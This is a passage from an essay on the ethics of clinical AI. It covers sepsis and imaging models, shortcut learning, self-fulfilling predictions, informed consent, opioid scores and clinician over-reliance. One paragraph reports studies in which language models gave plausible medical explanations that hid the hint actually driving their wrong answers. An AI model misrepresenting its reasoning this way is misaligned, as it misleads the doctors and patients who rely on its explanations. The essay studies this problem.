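A model may work equally well for two ethnic groups at one hospital but not at the next, because the groups' mix of ages can differ between hospitals. In Boston, the false-alarm rate among patients without sepsis was 0.8% for those under 34 and 32.2% for those over 69. Suppose these rates apply to both ethnic groups at two hospitals. At the first, half of the patients without sepsis in each group are under 34 and half are over 69, so both groups have a false-alarm rate of 16.5%. At the second, group A has the same mix of ages, but 80% of group B are over 69 and the rest are under 34. Group B's rate is therefore 26%, while group A's is still 16.5%.

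Training the model on more records from group B might do little to close this gap, because the problem affects older patients of any background. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) argue that a remedy works only if it suits the kind of shift, and they propose statistical tests to identify that kind. In this example, a test could compare patients of the same age and health at the two hospitals. If their false-alarm rates match, age explains the gap; otherwise, something else has changed, such as how nurses record vital signs. In two medical applications, Schrouff and colleagues found shifts more complex than researchers often assume, so a hospital may have to separate several causes.

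Models that developers have deliberately made fairer can also become less fair when used on different patients, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues found with chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). A developer's assurance that a model is fair is therefore weak evidence that it will be fair at a new hospital.

The 2026 tests of the sepsis model are more reassuring about race and sex. Wong and colleagues found that accuracy varied with each group's sepsis rate, but they saw no other major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. In Boston, however, the area under the curve was 0.75 for people over 69 and 0.87 for those under 34. Even if older patients' higher sepsis rate fully explains this gap, the model is still less useful to the patients who most often get sepsis.

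### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also cause a shift in the data, because doctors act on its output. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on this effect. When the data depend on the model, good accuracy after deployment may not mean that the model is helping anyone.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only patients with good prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, the results might be:

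| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 70% | 50% |
| Survivors when everyone had radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Survivors when only slow-growing tumours got it | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

When the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the group with the worse forecast, twenty more people die within six months, and the patients who still get radiotherapy gain nothing from it. Yet the model's area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because withholding treatment from that group makes the model separate the two groups better.

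A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in simple cases like this one, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. A model meant to improve treatment should therefore become less well calibrated once doctors use it.

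The hospital might respond to the poor calibration by retraining the model on the new data, which would make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that decides who gets ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Patients with a predicted survival below 10% don't get it. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with lung failure, so he goes without ECMO and dies, as do others like him. Retrained on these deaths, the model predicts 0% for the next such patient. Because these patients no longer get ECMO, nobody would find out if it improved enough to save them.

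Conversely, a useful model can look inaccurate when its warnings lead to effective treatment. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure, and prompt treatment prevents half of the expected cases. Only 20 patients have the problem, so the model seems to have doubled the true risk, and the hospital might switch off a tool that was working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility could change how we interpret results like those of the 2021 sepsis study. But it is unlikely to explain that model's poor performance. For its true sensitivity to have been 60%, its alarms would have had to prevent about 1,700 cases of sepsis, twice as many as the 843 it flagged.

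The 2026 study had the reverse problem. It counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alarm could prompt doctors to order both. Some alarms might therefore have been counted as correct only because they prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests that any such effect was small.

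A prediction can matter morally even if it doesn't change who dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) extends the usual worry about self-fulfilling predictions to those that change only how an outcome comes about. For example, doctors might withdraw life support from an unconscious man because a model predicts that he will die. He might have died three days later anyway, but he dies because of their decision, and they can't learn from his case whether the prediction was right.

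To find out whether a model helps, hospitals need to compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to a randomly chosen group of clinicians and not to others. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital that can't run one could at least record whether treatment and survival change in each group of patients after it introduces a model. Other changes at the hospital could affect these figures, but tracking them would give the hospital with the radiotherapy model a chance to notice the extra deaths.

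### Do hospitals owe patients local testing?

A hospital that installs a model without testing it locally exposes its patients to a danger they didn't choose and have no way to detect. The hospital holds the records that could reveal the danger. If the hospital could find out at a reasonable cost, failing to look is a lack of due care, and it arguably wrongs the patients even if none of them is injured. This argument depends on local results being hard to predict, and the sepsis studies strongly support that.

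Ardic and Dinc, who both work for organisations in the medical industry, find in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) that US, EU and British rules also increasingly call for testing under realistic conditions and monitoring after release. Manufacturers are responsible for much of this, and hospitals have to turn the general requirements into local procedures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that US and European regulators focus on monitoring accuracy, which would miss a harmful self-fulfilling prediction.

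Health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them internally, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Patel and colleagues searched for published tests of any Epic predictive model up to August 2025 and found 22 studies covering 34 sites, which is few for products used at hundreds of hospitals. Some hospitals test models without publishing the results, so 34 is a minimum. The count is also little help in estimating how many hospitals keep checking their models after the first test.

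Cost is the most obvious objection. Dutta and colleagues had to match the model's inputs to their own records, train it on about 250,000 past encounters and follow almost 200,000 new ones. A hospital with dozens of models can't do this for each of them every year, and the money might do more good spent on nurses. So the duty has to depend on how much harm a model could do. A model that can delay treatment for sepsis needs much closer attention than one that predicts who will miss an appointment.

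Small hospitals often have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely, and money alone won't solve that. The Massachusetts study included two critical access hospitals, which in the US are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, by the broadest definition. If one of them had 51 cases and the model caught 60%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 73%. A hospital of that size could fail to notice a serious decline in the model's performance for a year or more. Such hospitals would do better to pool their results or rely on a larger organisation, as these two did. The model's area under the curve was 0.89 in the small hospitals, the same as in the whole system. An independent rural hospital can't be blamed for having too few patients to do these statistics, but it can ask the vendor for results from similar hospitals.

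The most serious objection to testing is that it delays a tool that could save lives. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts in emergency departments were associated with 19% lower mortality. If 10% of sepsis patients would die without alerts, that reduction would mean 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. At a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year, six months of testing might therefore result in nine or ten avoidable deaths.

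That estimate assumes that the alerts caused the improvement and that the hospital's own tool is as good as those in the studies, which is what a test is meant to check. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes evidence from five hospitals on a different alert system, TREWS. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. But response times were not randomized, and clinicians may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save.

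The risk of delay is a good reason to test quickly, on past records where possible, and to let a promising tool run while the hospital monitors it. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study couldn't run both versions of the sepsis model silently because they needed one for patient care, so they switched to the new version and measured its performance from the start. The risk of delay is a much weaker defence for the organisations that were still using the first version in August 2025. They had had four years since the Michigan results to check it on their own patients, and a better version was available for most of that time.

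## Opaque errors, informed consent and the right to object

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients learns how often the model is wrong, but not which of today's patients it is wrong about. Doctors could spot more bad outputs if they could see how the model reached them. With many models they can't, and some ethicists argue that this wrongs patients even when the output is right, because patients can't properly consent to treatment based on advice that nobody can explain. The strength of that argument depends on exactly what doctors and patients cannot see.

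### Secret models, complex models and silent errors

A company may keep its model secret. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs such as age and blood pressure. A statistician could have followed it easily if Epic had published the weights, but Epic treated the model as proprietary, so patients and most outside researchers couldn't inspect it.

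Publishing a deep neural network helps much less, because it can have millions of weights that mean nothing individually. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, follows the sociologist Jenna Burrell in distinguishing among this complexity, secrecy, and a user's lack of technical training. A doctor who has never studied statistics may not understand logistic regression, but a colleague could explain it to her, which no colleague could do for the neural network.

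An error can also be silent, which means the wrong output looks like a right one. Simple, public models make silent errors too, because a doctor who sees "4% risk" on a screen has no particular reason to doubt it. A secret and complex model can also make errors that anyone would notice, such as recommending a thousand times the usual dose. Silent errors are the most direct danger to patients, and they get the worst detectability scores in a risk analysis. Secrecy and complexity add to the danger by making it harder to find out why an error happened and who else it will affect.

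### The pneumonia model and patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a famous silent error from a US project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

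The team also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records, but only because doctors usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

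Suppose 5 in 100 asthma patients died after receiving intensive care, but 20 in 100 would have died at home. A model trained on their records predicts a 5% risk. A test on more records from the same hospitals confirms this because those patients also received intensive care. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 15 more of every 100 asthma patients die. Their doctors would have seen a plausible prediction from a model that had passed its tests.

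The researchers inferred this flaw rather than observing it inside the neural network. They reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the network must have learned it too. They could have corrected the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without those patients. But they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found, perhaps one involving pregnant women, and decided the network was too risky to try on patients. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could change that weight by hand. The network never injured anyone, so the case is evidence of a hazard rather than of harm.

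Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from the project to build a model that was both accurate and readable. In simplified form:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Each f is a separate graph, so a doctor can see how much a feature raises or lowers the risk. The asthma graph again wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain had the same error, possibly because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a graph or redraw it. The model's area under the curve was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. The neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, so the readable model was only slightly less accurate than they were.

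Inspecting a model only helps if someone recognises the mistake. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they found the asthma rule absurd. They would probably have missed a false pattern that matched their expectations.

### Image models that recognise the hospital

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the NIH. A network trained on both sets got these results on new X-rays:

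| Source of the test X-rays | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH than on those from either hospital alone. In the combined set, most X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH, so a network could score well just by recognising the hospital, which doesn't help when every X-ray comes from the same one. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone gave an area under the curve of 0.861.

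To check whether a network could recognise the hospital, Zech and colleagues then trained one to do so. It was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would not have fixed the problem, because most other parts of an NIH image were also enough to identify its source.

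An experiment confirmed that the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut. When the researchers trained the network on data in which both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, it scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When they changed the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

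Using a model only in the hospital that trained it does not rule out shortcuts. Another network could always distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and the ward patients had more pneumonia. The researchers found out how it did this only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours.

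A model that relies on a shortcut may harm the patients who need it most. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well on patients whose doctors already know about the problem, but could miss a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed.

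Newer models still have this problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists known shortcuts such as the make of an MRI scanner and a surgeon's pen marks on the skin, and notes that networks also use cues that people can't see. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that makes realistic changes to real chest X-rays. Tests with it suggested that leading models for diagnosing several conditions at once may use shortcuts, perhaps by treating one condition as evidence of another.

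### What explanations show, and where they mislead

When developers can't or don't build a readable model, they can add an explanation afterwards. For images, this is often a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most influenced the output. One way to make such a map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. Another explanation method, LIME, makes many small changes to one patient's data, records the model's outputs and fits a much simpler model to them. The simpler model approximates the original only for cases close to that patient's.

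A saliency map can expose a shortcut located in one part of the image, such as the metal token. But as Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, a map can't show that a model relied on the overall brightness of an image, or which quality of a highlighted object mattered. If the map highlights a mole, the model may have responded to its ragged border or to the lighting. Saliency maps are therefore better evidence for a shortcut than against one. Highlighting on the token strongly suggests a shortcut, but a model can have good or bad reasons for relying on the lung.

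The map may also be wrong about the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Some methods fail basic checks of faithfulness. If researchers scramble what a model has learned and the map hardly changes, the map can't be showing what the model learned. In another check, researchers remove the regions that a map ranks highest and retrain the model. Several methods ranked regions little better than chance.

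These checks can mislead because blanking out part of a scan produces an image unlike those the model was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. Researchers have developed better ways to hide regions, but medical imaging teams don't yet commonly use the one recommended for vision transformers, a newer type of image model. The maps in a product that a hospital buys may therefore not have passed a good test.

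Hildt discusses a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with more than 82% accuracy. LIME, a method for explaining a model's outputs, highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have used different regions, in which case each map could correctly show what its network used. But a doctor would be mistaken to read any of the maps as showing where the disease was. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* similarly notes that explanations of this kind do not by themselves establish a biological mechanism or a cause.

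Explanations could also be worse for some patients than for others. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, so cancers in dense breasts are harder to see. If saliency maps are also less accurate for dense breasts, women whose scans are harder to read would get less reliable explanations. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) sets out an audit to test this by comparing the maps with outlines of the actual lesions. According to the paper, a 2026 systematic review had found no analysis of this question.

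Janizek and colleagues developed a method that explains a medical model's output in terms of concepts instead of locations in the image. A separate model first rates how strongly each image shows a concept, which can be any of about 20,000 common English words or a medical term. The method then finds the pattern of activity in the medical model that goes with the concept, and calculates how much the output would change if that pattern grew stronger. On artificial images, where the researchers knew the right answer, it correctly identified the effect of a misleading feature 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations. It did badly on concepts of position, such as left and right, which saliency maps handle well. It also needs access to the model's internal workings, so companies that reveal only their models' outputs prevent others from applying it directly.

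Language models can explain their answers in words, which are easier to follow than a heat map but not necessarily more faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial models on medical questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell substantially, and the explanations from two of the three models almost never mentioned the hint's influence. If a doctor mentions that she suspects a migraine, a model might give that diagnosis mostly because she suggested it, but present a persuasive list of symptoms as the reason. Patients may be especially easy to convince, since doctors who rated the explanations saw differences in quality between the models, but lay people found them all about equally good.

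*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted the steps of a model's written reasoning one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The other steps may still have mattered, since two steps may make the same point and either could be enough. But deleting steps improved answers about as often as it made them worse, which would be odd if the written reasoning was helping the model answer correctly. On 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect ones.

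### Does an opaque model undermine consent?

Suppose a surgeon recommends removing part of a woman's lung, mainly because a model has rated a spot on her scan as probable cancer. Neither of them can tell what the model responded to. The argument that this violates her autonomy runs as follows:

1. A patient's consent is valid only if she has the information that is material to her decision.
2. The reliability of the advice for this patient is material.
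3. An opaque model hides how reliable its advice is for this patient.

Therefore, if she agrees to the operation on the model's advice, her consent is impaired.

Medical ethicists widely accept the first premise. By a common standard, information is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant. But doctors can't pass on information that nobody has. People can validly consent to an experimental drug with unknown side effects, as long as researchers tell them the side effects are unknown. The surgeon could tell the patient that nobody has measured how well the model works on spots like hers. She needs to know this because she might then refuse the operation or ask for a biopsy first.

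Whether the second premise holds depends on how much the decision to operate depends on the model's advice. If a biopsy had already confirmed the cancer, the model's reliability would hardly matter to the patient. But when the model is the main reason for operating, almost anyone would want to know whether it is right 95% or 60% of the time.

The third premise is the weakest, because people can measure a model's reliability without understanding how it works. If the hospital had followed up 500 similar spots that the model rated as probable cancer, and found that 450 were cancer, the surgeon could tell the patient so. And even if the model were a simple formula printed on a card, she couldn't tell from reading it how often it was right.

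A defender of the premise can answer that the 90% figure describes a group, while the woman wants to know about herself. In the asthma case, a model that was accurate overall would have been dangerous for people with asthma. But most medical advice has the same limit. A surgeon who quotes a 2% risk of death is also describing a group, and the usual remedy is to get figures for patients more like the one being treated. An explanation could help by revealing that the woman is an exception, but an unfaithful one could give her unwarranted confidence.

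The argument is therefore an objection to models whose reliability nobody has measured for patients like her, and to companies that withhold their reliability results. It doesn't show that complexity alone impairs consent.

Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue that black-box medicine also conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deliberating together on shared information. If the woman asks why the spot is more likely to be cancer than an old scar, the surgeon can only repeat what the model reported. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, by Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), adds that a model recommending chemotherapy may contain judgements about pain or length of life that neither doctor nor patient can find. These hidden judgements are a good reason to be wary of opaque treatment recommendations, as they were with the fixed ranking of cancer drugs. They are less of a concern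 with a model that only estimates the chance of cancer and leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor and patient.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Opponents of a general duty to explain point out that medicine has never met that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to perform drastic mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, patients need evidence that a treatment works more than they need an explanation of how it works. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 80, a rule in favour of readable models would mean that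 ten more patients in every 100 miss an early diagnosis.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view called computational reliabilism, which holds that doctors are justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that a process is reliable includes tests against known answers, checks that the results hold up when conditions vary, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma also object that an after-the-fact explanation comes from another algorithm, which may be just as opaque, so doctors would need a reason to trust that one too. The research on saliency maps supports this objection, but it doesn't apply to the readable pneumonia model, because that model's graphs are the model itself.

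Durán and Jongsma also think that a reliable output does not settle what to do. Two doctors who accept the same estimate of a premature baby's risk of sepsis may still disagree about giving antibiotics before any symptoms appear.

Véliz and colleagues reply that a model reliable in one place and time may not be reliable in another. They imagine a model that diagnoses how serious a cancer is, and correctly learns to expect worse cancers in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep overestimating the severity of cancers from that district, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to notice, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like one whom surgery has saved. Aspirin's mechanism, by contrast, doesn't change from district to district. Durán and Jongsma accept that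 reliability differs between institutions, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology in New York and Copenhagen, so their view supports testing a model where it will be used.

*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a drug helps only at certain doses and in certain patients, and that researchers have to establish both. A model needs similar limits on its use, along with results for different groups of patients and a plan for monitoring. For example, the FDA's indication for IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with that eye disease. The evidence for IDx-DR does not show that it works for other patients, just as a trial in adults does not show that a drug is safe for babies.

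Even local testing might have missed the asthma problem. A hospital's own records would have confirmed that asthma patients rarely died, because its doctors had been sending them to intensive care. To discover the danger by testing, the hospital might have had to send some of these patients home and count the deaths. The researchers discovered it by reading a rule, which put nobody at risk. This is a strong reason to prefer a readable model for deciding who gets treatment, even if it is slightly less accurate. The argument is weaker for image models, because a doctor could not interpret a list of weights on individual pixels.

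### Must doctors tell patients about a model?

Surveys show that most patients want to know when AI plays a part in their care. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues that doctors nevertheless have no duty to tell them, at least about models that only give advice and do not change after approval. Hatherley rejects four arguments for such a duty.

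One argument for disclosure is that models carry risks patients should know about. Hatherley answers that if a model is that risky, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or not use it. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility onto them and could give the hospital an excuse when something goes wrong.

Another argument for disclosure is that the use of AI is material, because many patients would change their decision if they knew about it. Hatherley replies that how patients would react doesn't determine what doctors must tell them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but he would have no duty to tell them he is gay. Doctors also rely on half-remembered lectures and on how their recent patients fared, and nobody expects them to disclose these influences.

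Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI in their diagnosis because they have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Patients can exercise this right only if they know that AI is being used. Hatherley objects that the same reasoning would let patients refuse any practice that reasonably worried them, and that hospitals might have to keep a second set of scanners without machine learning.

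The remaining argument appeals to autonomy and shared decisions. Hatherley replies that telling a patient about an opaque model does not make the model less opaque.

These replies are good arguments against a duty to mention every piece of software. They are less convincing when a model has a large effect on a serious decision. The reply about risk assumes that hospitals meet their responsibilities, but many introduce sepsis tools without testing them. A patient at such a hospital would benefit from knowing that a model was used, since she could ask for a second opinion. A consent form does not excuse a careless surgeon, and telling patients about a model need not excuse a hospital that failed to test it.

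The comparison with lectures also fails when a model scores a particular patient. She can't correct what her doctor remembers from medical school, but she may be able to correct a wrong entry in her record that has raised her score. The man with heart failure, whose doctors never mentioned his estimated risk of dying, has a fairly weak complaint if the score only reminded them to bring up palliative care. His complaint is much stronger if the score led them to stop offering him a treatment, because he might have known something that would have changed their minds.

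### Opioid scores and the patient who can't object

US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and software such as NarxCare turns a patient's records into scores meant to warn of misuse or overdose. Doctors and pharmacists can check the scores before supplying painkillers. In a 2021 *Wired* article, Maia Szalavitz described a woman with severe endometriosis pain who was refused opioids in hospital and then dropped by her doctor. The woman came to believe that her score was high because vets had prescribed drugs for her dogs under her name.

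The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi argued in 2023 that using opioid scores can wrong patients as knowers, people whose knowledge of their own pain and history deserves a hearing. Pozzi builds on Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Doctors may treat the score as objective and the patient's account as suspect. The patient can't contest the score because she doesn't know how the software calculated it. Pozzi considers this an injustice in itself, in addition to any pain the patient suffers without treatment.

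Doctors have reasons to look beyond what patients tell them, because some people hide an addiction and a database can reveal a combination of drugs that could kill. Giving less weight to someone's word because of good evidence is not unjust, and on Fricker's account neither is an innocent mistake about their credibility. Software has no prejudices of its own, although its scores may reflect other people's.

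Pozzi's argument is strongest when doctors trust the score more than the evidence justifies. A patient with several serious illnesses may have several prescribers, so a score that counts prescribers will make her look more suspicious because she is sicker. If her doctor stops listening to her because of the score, he has discounted what she says without a good reason, and the fault lies in how he uses the score.

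The EU's data protection regulation lets patients contest significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The rule would not normally cover a decision that a doctor helped make. But in 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case about credit, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover a medical score that doctors almost always follow.

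A patient can often contest a score without understanding the algorithm. The woman with the dogs needed to know that the score existed, see the prescriptions behind it and reach someone with the authority to correct the record. A hospital could offer all of this even if the score came from a neural network. She might not be able to prove that the dogs' prescriptions had raised her score, but staff could remove those prescriptions, run the model again and see whether the score fell.

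## Over-reliance on faulty advice, and who is responsible

Clinicians can stop an AI's error only if they notice it, and in experiments they often accept wrong advice, including advice that a trained person could have recognized as wrong. This weakens the reassurance hospitals often give about faulty AI, that a clinician makes the final decision. When a patient is injured as a result, the clinician may have had no good way of spotting the fault, while the people who built the model never met the patient. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed, although mock jurors usually blame someone.

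### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Complacency is a related habit of checking a machine less closely because it has usually been right. For example, a pharmacist shows automation bias by giving the software's dose despite seeing that it conflicts with the reference book, and complacency by no longer checking the book.

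Complacency is partly reasonable. A radiologist who checks 50 outputs a day from a model that is right 98% of the time will find about one error a day. If the model is right 99.8% of the time, she will find one every ten days, and the checking takes as long as before. This means that a better model does not always make patients safer:

errors that reach patients = model's error rate × share of errors the clinician misses

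Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors miss 20% of its errors. Then 2% of patients are exposed to an uncaught error. If a new model is wrong in only 4% of cases, but doctors trust it so much that they miss 60% of its errors, the figure rises to 2.4%.

Heavy workloads make over-reliance worse because accepting advice is quicker than checking it, and inexperience makes it worse too. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Nobody graded the mammograms without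 a suggestion, so some of the drop might be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to grade, but that probably doesn't explain most of it.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw the output of an ordinary model for some patients and, for others, that of a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in people aged 80 or over. Some clinicians were also given explanations, in the form of heat maps of what had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

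| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps could have exposed the biased models, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. But they reduced the loss of accuracy by only about two points, which could be due to chance. Bad advice lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as ordinary advice raised it. If those effects held in a real hospital, and more than about a fifth of patients got advice as bad as the biased model's, clinicians without heat maps would do better with no AI. Clinicians might do better in practice than in the experiment, though, since they could examine the patient and order more tests.

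Other research on explanations is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or showing the model's uncertainty. In 38 of these, such features improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret, but in 22, some styles of explanation added to clinicians' mental effort or led them to rely on the AI too much.

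Language models add another problem because they can present wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 clinicians worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. One surgeon said that junior doctors usually show signs when they make a mistake, such as a hesitant voice, but that a junior doctor given a confident wrong answer by AI "may not feel able to question it".

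Teaching doctors about AI does not solve over-reliance. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half got sound advice on every case and scored 85%. The other half got advice with planted errors in three cases and scored 73%. No group worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) concludes that most evidence of harm from relying on it has similar limits.

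Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, did include unaided decisions. They asked 21 clinicians to each review four records of children who might have autism, two with AI support and two without. The clinicians were right 57% of the time with the AI and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the AI was right and never when it was wrong, while fully trained clinicians did about equally well either way. The percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong advice, four of them by trainees, so this result is weak evidence by itself, though it fits the pattern in the mammogram experiment. The clinicians' confidence stayed high whether or not the AI was right, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the errors.

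Clinicians also ignore good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and doctors without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors have trouble telling which advice to believe. In some tasks, combining clinicians and AI clearly helps. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The experiments therefore do little to justify keeping AI out of hospitals, but they give hospitals good reason not to count a clinician as a safeguard until someone has measured how many errors that clinician catches.

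### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who rely on AI to find abnormalities might also become worse at finding them on their own. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths during colonoscopy. The doctors used it for some patients and not for others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If lost skill explains the whole drop, about six more in every 100 of these patients would have gone home with an undetected adenoma.

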